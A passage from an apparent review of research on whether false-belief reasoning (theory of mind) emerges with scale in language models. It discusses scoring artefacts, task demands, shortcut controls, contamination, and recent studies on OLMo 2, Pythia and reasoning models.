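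The second fall is no larger than the extra prompts alone could explain, so it does not show that davinci-003 had relied on a shortcut, such as assuming that the character is always wrong. Without controls, a task has four prompts, so solving 60% of tasks implies answering about 88% of prompts correctly. Adding twelve prompts of the same difficulty would have reduced the score to 0.6⁴, or 13%, which is lower than the 20% Kosinski found.

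These results are not good evidence about scale, however they are scored, because Kosinski lists davinci-002, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo at the same 175 billion parameters and gives no size for ChatGPT-4.

### What graded scores hide

The obvious alternative is partial credit, the share of parts a model gets right:

$$\text{partial credit} = \frac{\text{number of correct parts}}{L}$$

Scoring each question separately would be misleading on Kosinski's tasks. A model could always name the object's real location or the container's real contents without considering what anyone believes. It would correctly answer all eight questions about reality, and also the six belief questions in the true-belief controls, where the character's belief is correct. It would score 14 out of 16, or 87.5%, with no theory of mind, but would solve no tasks under Kosinski's rule.

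In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection to Schaeffer's edit distance. They argue that smooth substitutes reveal too little about the result people care about, such as whether the whole answer is correct. A model that adds each column but never carries would compute 4,276 + 3,518 as 7,784 instead of 7,794. It would get three of the four digits right without being able to do the sum.

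Other graded scores use the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. In Sean's story, the simplest is the probability of the correct answer, *p*(box). A variant divides this by the total for both locations:

$$q = \frac{p(\text{box})}{p(\text{box}) + p(\text{basket})}$$

The log-odds score carries the same information as *q* on a different scale, since log *p*(box) − log *p*(basket) equals log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

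For *M* questions with several options each, the Brier score is

$$B = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j}\left(y_{ij} - p_{ij}\right)^2$$

where *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the probability the model gives to option *j* of question *i*, and *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. With two options, a model that always gives each of them 50% scores 0.5.

These scores can lead to different conclusions about the same models. In this invented example, four models of increasing size complete Sean's story. The Brier score uses each location's probability divided by the total for both locations.

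| Model | *p*(box) | *p*(basket) | Passes? | *q* | Log-odds | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1% | 3% | No | 25% | −1.10 | 1.13 |
| B | 10% | 30% | No | 25% | −1.10 | 1.13 |
| C | 30% | 32% | No | 48% | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| D | 50% | 40% | Yes | 56% | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Between models A and B, the probabilities of the correct answer and the wrong one, "basket", both rise tenfold. B has therefore only learned to expect one of the two containers at this point in the sentence. Log-odds and *q* correctly show no change, but they don't show that A gives 96% of its probability to other words and would hardly ever name either location.

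The Brier score improves greatly between B and C, although C has only lost its preference for the wrong answer and has no real preference for the right one. Du and colleagues found something similar on their two collections of four-option exam questions. The Brier score began improving before the loss fell to the threshold at which accuracy began to rise, but until then it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option 25%. A model that put all its probability on one arbitrary option would average 1.5, so it could halve its score just by spreading that probability evenly. This weakens Schaeffer's result for LaMDA, since a smooth fall in the Brier score may begin long before a model can identify the right answers. Plotting the score of a uniform guess on the same graph would help to distinguish lower confidence from knowledge of the answers.

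For false-belief tasks, a better graded score compares the log-odds in matching stories:

$$D = \text{log-odds}_{\text{Sean away}} - \text{log-odds}_{\text{Sean watching}}$$

A model that always names the real location scores zero on *D*, and so does one with a fixed bias towards the word "box". A positive score means Sean's absence makes the model more likely to answer "box". The score can be positive even if "basket" is the more likely answer in both stories, so researchers should report *D* alongside the pass rate.

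Strict scoring is still useful for deciding whether a model has the full ability, because getting all eight scenarios right rules out several simple strategies. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask Kosinski for further tests of remaining explanations, such as associative learning.

### Success rates too small for the test to register

A test with few items can also create a flat stretch. A model with a 1% chance of solving each item has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of scoring zero on a 40-item test. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is 96%. So the success rate could rise tenfold between two models while both probably score zero. Researchers would need about 300 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at a rate of 1%.

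Another remedy is to sample many answers to the same item. Hu and colleagues do this with a method called PassUntil, which generates answers to an item until a fixed number *r* of them are correct, and estimates the model's success rate as

$$PU = \frac{r}{K}$$

where *K* is the total number of answers. They usually set *r* to 1 or 2, and stop after 100,000 answers if the model keeps failing. Easy items therefore take little computing time, and the method can still detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

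One study used two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one trained on code and the other on code and text. On one programming problem, the three smallest code models never succeeded. Among larger ones, the success rate rose from 0.06% at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.19% at 0.9 billion and 0.81% at 1.5 billion. If each model had made only one attempt, all of them would almost certainly have failed.

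Hu and colleagues then used the smaller models to predict how well the 2.4-billion-parameter model would perform. Their most accurate of four predictions was for the code series, where they expected 5.987% of programming attempts to succeed and 5.990% did. Their least accurate was for a task in which models identify films from emojis. They predicted a success rate of 0.311% and the actual rate was 0.261%, an error of 19%, which is still impressive for a rate that most tests would record as zero.

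Repeated sampling measures a model's chances on particular items more precisely, but it doesn't make a set of 40 stories any larger. It also counts lucky guesses as correct. Hu and colleagues had to remove films with common words as titles, such as *It*, because small models often produced those words by accident.

For the same reason, they don't apply PassUntil to multiple-choice questions, where guessing often succeeds. This makes it unsuitable for a single false-belief prompt with two likely answers, and it wouldn't work well for Kosinski's complete tasks either. A model choosing at random between two answers to every prompt would solve a task about once in 65,536 attempts, so 100,000 samples would probably include a success by chance.

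It takes less computation to estimate the success rate on each prompt and multiply the sixteen rates together. This is valid when a model answers each prompt separately, because its random choices on one prompt don't affect the next. Kosinski collected 1,000 completions per prompt from ChatGPT-4 for the popcorn task. Nearly all the success rates were above 99%. The exception was the control in which the character looks inside the bag before reading the label, where ChatGPT-4 wrongly expected her to report chocolate 11.5% of the time. The main scoring used the setting that makes answers least random, so the task counted as solved and the results didn't show this weakness.

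### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some apparent jumps remain after these corrections, including Du and colleagues' loss threshold for exam questions. Hu and colleagues found another kind, which they call accelerated emergence.

Their starting point is the same smooth formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use. If a model's success rate is exp(−*cN*<sup>−*α*</sup>), where *c* and *α* are now both positive, then

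$$\log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

This is a straight downward line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. Requiring *L* equally difficult parts to be right moves the line up by log *L* without changing its slope. If some parts improve faster than others, the line becomes less steep as models grow, because the slowest-improving part increasingly limits the result. So if every part follows the formula, all-or-nothing scoring can't make the line steeper.

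The line did get steeper on five of eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting dates with exclamation marks between the numbers. On those five, larger models improved faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues suggest that models contain several competing circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a method, and that a better circuit takes over as models grow. A formula with two circuits fit the curves better, but it also has more adjustable constants, and there were only seven model sizes and twenty questions per task. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial. The faster improvement itself is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason not to assume that finer measurement will make every ability predictable.

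A Korean benchmark is useful for testing whether errors that build up over several steps can explain a jump. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) gave 20 models 50 questions that required converting dates in five steps, and 50 that required working out a person's zodiac animal from clues about age and status in up to seven steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations solved almost none of the questions, and scores rose sharply above that level.

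GPT-4o compared each answer with a worked solution and identified the first mistake. Son and colleagues used this to calculate, for each step, the share of questions that a model had right up to that point. They fitted straight lines to the results of all but the five best models and used the lines to predict how those five would do. The predictions worked for the intermediate steps and failed only for the final answer, which suggests that the apparent jump comes from accumulated errors, not a new capability.

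Their step-by-step results point to a different explanation, at least for dates. Most of the weaker models apparently couldn't do the last step, which converts a date from the solar to the traditional lunar calendar. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached that step on 15 questions and completed it on only 2, while GPT-4o reached it on 20 and completed it on 14. If accumulated errors were the main problem, weaker models would seldom reach the last step but would usually complete it when they did. A straight line fitted to scores near zero was bound to miss any later rise.

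The zodiac questions end with a much easier step, dividing a year by 12 and matching the remainder to an animal. Here the results from the Qwen2.5 family, whose models all trained on 18 trillion tokens, look more gradual:

| Qwen2.5 model | Questions that reached the last step | Questions completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7B | 5 | 0 |
| 14B | 14 | 6 |
| 32B | 14 | 8 |
| 72B | 14 | 10 |

The three largest models reached the last step equally often, so the differences in their final scores come entirely from how well they completed it. The numbers are small, and the 7-billion-parameter model may have been unlucky on its five questions, but the result still illustrates why it helps to record where each answer goes wrong. Son and colleagues could predict the intermediate steps and still miss the final answer because the last step needed a separate skill that success on the earlier steps didn't measure.

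## Ruling out failures and passes that have other causes

A score shows how often a model answers correctly, but not why. Small models may fail a false-belief test for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as not understanding the question, and large models may pass it by using a shortcut. If both happen in one series of models, scores can rise steeply with scale even though no model is better than the others at tracking what people believe.

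### Small models and the demands of a test

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability under study. A young child may understand that Sean is mistaken about his book but get confused by the question. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman point out that simpler tests have revealed some theory of mind in children who would fail the usual ones.

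Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, investigated whether task demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They measured each of four abilities in two ways:

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
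| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Give them a higher probability than the other options |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer to a puzzle | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the intuitive one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Predict it after a prompt that asks for the next word | Predict it directly from the passage |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Give the grammatical one a higher probability |

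Models generally did better with the less demanding method, but this advantage shrank as they got larger. The decrease was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the puzzles, where larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. Hu and Frank plot the size of the advantage instead of summarising it in one number. The advantage varied between model families, and in Pythia it hardly changed with model size on several tasks. They also tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on digit patterns and word prediction, and both abilities appeared earlier in training with the less demanding method.

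Guessing may explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that can't identify the pattern will sometimes pick the right option by luck, but it will almost never write the right digits that way. This explanation doesn't apply to grammar, where both methods offer two choices, or to word prediction, where both measure the probability of the same word.

None of these tasks involves theory of mind, but the same effect could easily create a jump in false-belief scores. Suppose four models of increasing size can all solve 80% of the stories and guess between two locations on the rest. Each would score 90% if it always understood the question. If they understand it 10%, 30%, 90% and 95% of the time, and otherwise guess, they will score 54%, 62%, 86% and 88%. The 24-point jump between the second and third models would come entirely from understanding the question more often.

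### Four ways to test a weak model

Comparing the probabilities of "box" and "basket" is the least demanding way to test a base model. With the true-belief control ruling out the effect of words like "thinks", the comparison can reveal a slight preference for the right answer long before the model can answer questions.

Asking a direct question shows whether a model can use what it knows on request. For models with post-training, this isn't always harder than having their answer probabilities compared. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, gave GPT-3 davinci-003 questions about everyday social situations. The model got 55% right when they compared answer probabilities, 60% when it chose from a list, and 68% when it reasoned step by step first. GPT-4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning (72%) than when it simply chose from a list (79%). No single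 method is best for every model, so it is safer to report results from several.

Solved examples in the prompt can teach a model the expected answer format. If a small model passes a false-belief test after seeing examples on an unrelated topic, such as the colours of objects, it probably failed earlier because of the format. A pass after seeing solved false-belief stories is harder to interpret, because those examples could also teach the model to name the original location every time.

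Light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, raises a stronger form of the same problem because it changes the model itself. A small model that passes after fine-tuning on unrelated questions probably had some of the ability already, but one that needs hundreds of false-belief stories may have learned the task from them. Researchers can estimate how much a model learns from the stories alone by giving the same fine-tuning to a network with random parameters. But Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which models did poorly on conversations where participants had different information, even after fine-tuning.

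### Shortcuts that pass standard stories

The transparent popcorn bag mentioned earlier is one of eight alterations that Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made to Kosinski's stories. In the original versions, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a "chocolate" label, and John leaves a cat in a basket, which Mark moves to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 passed both. Each alteration changes the right answer, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the old one:

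| Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---:|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes tells her the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
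| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

However, a model's answer to a single story can change for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Ullman also tested the transparent bag story with an ending about what Sam loves eating, and GPT-3.5 correctly favoured "popcorn" at 58%. In an earlier version of the experiment, an accidental double space had made "chocolate" the most likely answer, at 53%.

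Shapira and colleagues tested similar alterations on a series of OpenAI models. On standard moved-object stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of belief questions correctly. When the containers were transparent, GPT-4 got none right, while the older davinci-002 got 66.7%. When the object was on the containers instead of in them, davinci-002 got 71.4% and GPT-4 again got none. These percentages are rough because there were only 73 moved-object questions in all. Still, theory of mind would seem to be emerging if we looked only at the standard stories, and disappearing if we looked only at these two alterations.

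A model that always named the original location would get 100% on the standard stories and 0% with transparent containers, which is close to GPT-4's result. But it would also get 0% when someone tells the character about the move, and GPT-4 got 83.3% on those stories. GPT-4 therefore seems to have accounted for what characters were told, but not what they could see. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the mislabelled-container stories one step at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents, which is a different weakness from failing to understand that beliefs can be false.

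### New stories and matched controls

Altered stories can also cause false failures, because they are often longer and require more physical reasoning. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that people also did worse on altered stories in a recent experiment, although models did even worse. They also warn that a story's wording can mislead. One of Shapira's stories says that a hard drive's label "confusingly" reads "video files", which hints that somebody will be confused, when the correct answer is that nobody is.

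A matched control can separate these explanations. Saying that Sam's bag is made of blue plastic adds about as much text as saying that it is transparent, but leaves her belief false. If accuracy falls equally for both bags, the extra detail is probably the problem. If it falls only for the transparent bag, researchers can ask the model whether Sam can see the popcorn, to test whether it understood what "transparent" means.

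Counterbalancing means swapping features of a story so that no simple preference can produce a high score. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away, a model may correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. That model will fail a second version in which the fork starts in the bedroom and ends up in the kitchen. Researchers also need to counterbalance the order in which the story mentions the locations and the wording of stories used to train probes.

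Contamination, the presence of test items in the training text, is a particular problem for studies of scale because larger models tend to memorise more. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tests. Shapira and colleagues found that the best models did better on older datasets, possibly because the models had seen them or because newer datasets are harder. Researchers can search the training text of open models such as Pythia and OLMo for the test stories. For closed models, they can compare scores on published stories with scores on new ones of the same structure.

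A new story may not stay new for long, because developers of closed models may train on examples that exposed earlier failures, a practice Hu, Sosa and Ullman call "training away". They recommend using open models that no longer change. Even an unpublished story may follow a familiar template. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), models sometimes identified a story as a classic false-belief test while reasoning about it.

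### Matching answers or matching the computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman's main criticism is that researchers mean different things when they say that a model has theory of mind. Some mean only that it gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it also reaches them by a comparable computation. A system can give the same answers without a comparable computation. For example, a lookup table that gains an entry after every mistake will get more and more multiplication questions right without learning to multiply.

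Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer the second meaning and recommend tests based on a specific account of the computation, such as working backwards from a person's actions to the beliefs and goals that probably caused them. The distinction also matters for emergence, because answers and computation could develop differently. The lookup table would improve gradually, while a model might learn a general method of multiplication quite suddenly.

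One reply is that people use shortcuts too. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is, and a reader doesn't need to track four separate beliefs. People got 41.7% of these fourth-order questions right when a shortcut could help, but only 6.7% when it couldn't. This was a small pilot with three stories, which participants couldn't reread.

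So a shortcut alone doesn't show that a model lacks something people have. But people cope better than models with changes such as the transparent bag, which suggests that people don't rely on all the same shortcuts. Psychologists also disagree about how people attribute beliefs, so it is hard to say what a comparable computation would be. Some think people apply a theory of behaviour, while others think they imagine themselves in the other person's place.

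Another criticism is that the tests make it obvious that somebody's beliefs matter, whereas in ordinary life people have to notice this themselves. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, asked models how many layers of belief each question in two difficult benchmarks required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so its errors in answering the questions must mostly come from the reasoning that follows. A model could therefore pass such tests and still fail to consider other people's beliefs when nobody prompts it to.

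### Results from 2025 and 2026

Standard false-belief stories are now too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on the ones de Haan and colleagues used, including stories about what one character thinks another believes. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the location that matched the character's belief at all three reasoning settings. GPT-4o assigned it between 43% and 77%, depending on the condition.

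Models still fail some altered stories. De Haan and colleagues wrote new versions of seven of Ullman's eight alterations. Claude got full marks on five of them with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and 70% without it. Every model scored zero on the other two, transparent containers and objects placed on containers, except that GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers. GPT-4 had failed on the same two alterations in 2023.

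De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories require a mental picture of the room. They may also be ambiguous, because someone coming home might go straight to where he left an object before looking around. It would help to know how people answer them. The set also has only two questions per alteration.

De Haan and colleagues think that extended reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions already within their reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind. If so, a jump between an ordinary model and a reasoning model would be weak evidence about the effects of scale. However, they could compare Claude with its reasoning on and off, but not with its base model.

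The results they reproduce from Kim and colleagues (2025) are less encouraging about extended reasoning. These results come from a paraphrased version of ToMi, a collection of computer-generated stories about moved objects. The last column below is the sum of the two scores minus 100, so a model that always named the original location would get zero and a perfect model would get 100.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Sum minus 100 |
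|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 |

Extra reasoning mostly made o3-mini more likely to assume that the character was wrong, which makes its theory of mind look almost perfect on false-belief stories alone. Extra reasoning did improve o1 somewhat. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the low true-belief scores. When You and colleagues checked second-order questions in the original ToMi, the answers they derived from the stories matched the official ones on every false-belief question but on only 68% of the others. If the paraphrased version has the same fault, a perfect model would score about 68% on true beliefs, which is still far above 28.5%.

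Higher-order questions are harder, provided that they really require several layers of belief. You and colleagues check this by taking the chain of names one step at a time: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each step *j*, they find the latest event *s*<sub>*j*</sub> that settles the belief. The effective order of a question with *k* names is the number of different events:

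$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \leq k$$

Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in the Hi-ToM benchmark had an effective order of four. In another test, on which GPT-4 reportedly beat people at sixth-order reasoning, none of the questions checked had an effective order above three.

You and colleagues then wrote questions that do require every layer and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models answered directly, their average score fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth order. On the narrative stories, the fourth-order score reached 39.3% with a prompt to reason step by step and 60.5% with extended reasoning. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working through the layers, and a model's score without reasoning can greatly understate what it can do.

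Tests in an unfamiliar form are a further check. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two copies of a model receive different professions and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. In one condition, only the first player knows the other's profession, so the sensible choice is the word associated with the second player. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this choice nearly every time, while most of the other 13 models, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters, coordinated on it in about 20% to 30% of games.

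The apparent sharp divide may not reflect social reasoning alone, because the game also requires word associations and strategic reasoning, which smaller models may lack. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an advantage because it had generated the word lists. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew.

### A checklist for suspected artefacts

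Researchers learn the most from these controls when they apply them to every model in a series, because an artefact may affect only the smallest or the largest models.

| Suspected artefact | Control | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the question | Compare the probabilities of the two story endings | Small models distinguish false-belief from true-belief stories, and the jump shrinks or moves to a smaller size |
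| The model doesn't know the answer format | Give examples from an unrelated task | Scores rise although the examples contain nothing about beliefs |
| The story is too long or complicated | Add details of equal length that change nobody's belief | Accuracy falls as much as it does with the real alteration |
| A common-sense inference is missing | State it outright, for example that Sam can see the popcorn | The failure disappears |
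| The model always names the original location | Add true-belief stories | False-belief scores are high and true-belief scores are far below chance |
| The model prefers a particular word, position or usual location | Swap the locations and the order in which they appear | The answer follows that feature and not the character's belief |
| The model has memorised the story | Search the training text, or write new stories with the same structure | The text contains the story, or published stories get much higher scores than new ones |
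| The model has memorised the template | Change what the character sees or hears | The model gives the standard answer although it understands the change |
| Fine-tuning taught the task | Fine-tune a network with random parameters in the same way | That network improves by a similar amount |
| A higher-order question has a shortcut | Count the events needed to settle each layer of belief | Scores are high only where several layers depend on the same event |
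| Extended reasoning, not scale, causes the jump | Test the same model with reasoning on and off | Switching reasoning on produces a similar jump |

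## Looking for precursors of false-belief reasoning in behaviour

Three studies from 2026 apply several of these controls to whole series of open models. All three measure the probabilities that models assign to the two locations in the 192 passages Trott and colleagues wrote to test GPT-3, so their results are unusually easy to compare. Beyond measuring pass rates, two follow models through training, and one tests whether a model understands the basic facts of a story before it can predict what a character believes.

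### One set of passages

Four two-way choices produce the sixteen versions of each story: whether Sean sees the move, whether the last sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", which location the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every passage mentions both locations twice, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent one.

Every false-belief passage has a true-belief partner with the same ending and order of mention, so a model that ignores what Sean saw will get exactly one of the two right. It will score 50% overall, whether it names the original location, the last one mentioned, or the original location only after "thinks". A score reliably above 50% means the model responds to whether Sean saw the move, though it may be responding to phrases such as "while he is away" without representing a belief.

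The human score of 82.7% reflects the accuracy of careful readers rather than everyone who took the test. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, each of whom read one passage, and excluded 513 for failing questions about where the object really was. Before any exclusions, accuracy was only 55.8%, partly because many people named neither location. The exclusions seem reasonable, since most wrong answers to the check questions suggested inattention.

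### Forty-one finished models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the passages to 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They tested whether each model's log-odds depended on what the character knew, after allowing for the ending and the order of mention. The effect was significant in 14 models, always in the right direction. On average, the models got 56.4% of passages right, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, got 74.5%, the same as GPT-3.

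Some of the 27 models without a significant result may still have a weaker form of the ability, which is what a search for precursors should look for. A significance test imposes a cutoff, as a pass mark does, and the one that 14 models passed was strict because the researchers corrected for testing 41 models. With only twelve stories, the test could easily miss a weak effect.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the number of training tokens nor instruction tuning had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for size. This looks like gradual growth, although the researchers fitted one straight line to several model families, which can hide jumps. The three factors together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy, so much of the difference between models had other causes. For instance, OLMo 2 13B did better than the 32-billion-parameter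 model from the same family.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues also tested whether the models could account for people's answers. They predicted participants' answers from each model's log-odds, then checked whether adding information about what the character saw improved the prediction. It did for all 41 models. People were more sensitive to the character's knowledge than any of the models, although the models were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

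Like GPT-3, people named the original location more often when the passage ended with "thinks", and the size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. The effect was stronger in larger models, which complicates any study of scale. A larger model may do better on false-belief stories because it tracks what characters saw, because it associates "thinks" more strongly with the original location, or both.

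### False-belief scores that rise while true-belief scores fall

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, separated these two influences. They tested 17 models from six families and searched the training data of the fully open ones to confirm that it didn't contain the test passages. Larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones.

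The pattern is clearest in OLMo 2 at the end of its main training stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each percentage based on 48 passages. As with the earlier ToMi scores, adding the false-belief and true-belief scores and subtracting 100 gives zero for a model whose answers don't depend on what the character saw.

| Ending | Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
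| "goes to get" | False belief | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| "goes to get" | True belief | 77.1 | 100 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| "goes to get" | **Sum minus 100** | **2** | **4** | **44** | **58** |
| "thinks" | False belief | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| "thinks" | True belief | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| "thinks" | **Sum minus 100** | **4** | **25** | **13** | **33** |

Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the sum minus 100 falls from 25 to 13. Over that interval, the model mainly becomes more likely to name the original location after "thinks", whatever the character had seen, doing so 44% of the time at the smaller size and 88% at the larger. A researcher who used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would see accuracy rise from 29% to 56%, 94% and 98%, and might well report that theory of mind emerges between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

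The "goes to get" passages give a better reason to suspect a real change, because the sum rises from 4 to 44 between the same two models. But the 7-billion-parameter model may have been closer to solving them than its accuracy suggests. It named the object's current location in 98% of these passages, so even if it was somewhat sensitive to what the character saw, its accuracy would barely show it. The difference in log-odds between matching passages, *D*, could reveal that sensitivity. Four model sizes are also too few to settle whether the change is sudden.

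These results also differ from those of Trott, Taylor and colleagues. Averaged over all four conditions, the 13-billion-parameter model gets 64% right here and the 32-billion one 73%, while in the other study the smaller model got 74.5% and did better than the larger one. One study tested the models at the end of the main training stage, and the other tested the finished releases. They also calculated the probability of a word differently when the tokenizer could split it or continue it. The smaller model's scores differ by about ten points on the same passages, which is a reason not to conclude much from small differences between models.

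Post-training changed the pattern without removing it. Across the 17 models, instruction-tuned versions did better overall than base models and improved most on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get". Versions with extra training in reasoning also did better overall, but worse on those same passages and on true-belief ones. However, the test measured only the probability of the next word, without letting the reasoning models work through the story first, so it doesn't show how they would perform if they could.

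### Testing the effect of "thinks" directly

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tried to produce the effect of "thinks" artificially in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. They gave the model pairs of passages that were identical except that one ended in "thinks" and the other in "goes to get", and recorded its internal activations at the last word. They subtracted the average activations for "goes to get" from the average for "thinks" to get a "think vector", which they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model read a new passage. They calculated the vector for each story from the other eleven to avoid giving away information about that story.

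The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to false-belief passages ending in "goes to get" raised accuracy, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. On true-belief passages with the same ending, the effects were reversed. Subtracting the vector also improved accuracy on true-belief passages ending in "thinks", where the model had too often answered as if the character were mistaken. But on false-belief passages ending in "thinks", both adding and subtracting the vector lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that adding it was redundant there and only disrupted the model.

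This is strong evidence that the ending can push the model towards one location. But it isn't clear that the verb "thinks" is responsible, because the endings differ in other ways. One describes where Sean believes the book is, while the other describes him getting it, and he can only get a book from where it really is. A reader might complete "goes to get the book from the" with the real location for that reason alone. It would help to test other verbs, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend, especially with the rest of the sentence unchanged. If "thinks" is responsible, "Sean believes the book is in the" should have much the same effect, but replacing "believes" with "knows" should not.

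### When the ability appears in training

Training checkpoints can show when sensitivity to beliefs appears and what appears before it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed three OLMo 2 models and several Pythia models through training. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved towards the end of the main training stage. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough data to develop this sensitivity.

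Alternatively, false-belief reasoning may simply need enough compute. The table below combines their models with base GPT-3 from the original study by Trott and colleagues. The OLMo 2 accuracies are averages of the four conditions above, and the compute figures use the standard estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Passages correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia | 12B | 0.3T | 2.2 × 10²² | About 50% |
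| OLMo 2 | 1B | 4T | 2.4 × 10²² | 52% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 3.9T | 1.6 × 10²³ | 57% |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.3T | 3.1 × 10²³ | 60% |
| OLMo 2 | 13B | 5T | 3.9 × 10²³ | 64% |

The large Pythia model and the small OLMo 2 model failed for apparently opposite reasons, but they used almost the same compute. GPT-3 had no more training text than Pythia but did better than chance. Accuracy rises with compute throughout the table. However, the model families also differ in the quality of their training text, and the GPT-3 score comes from a slightly different measure that counted only its most probable next word.

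The OLMo 2 checkpoints offer a cleaner test. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on about 2.1 trillion tokens took as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model's entire main training stage. If only compute matters, the two models should be about equally sensitive to beliefs at those points, but if size has a separate effect, the larger model should be more sensitive.

Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy appeared to rise abruptly on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get" and fall abruptly on true-belief passages ending in "thinks". We would expect both changes if the model simply became more inclined to name the original location, so they are not good evidence that it suddenly began to reason about beliefs. The timing is also uncertain, because Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, which are furthest apart at the end of training,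 when the change occurred.

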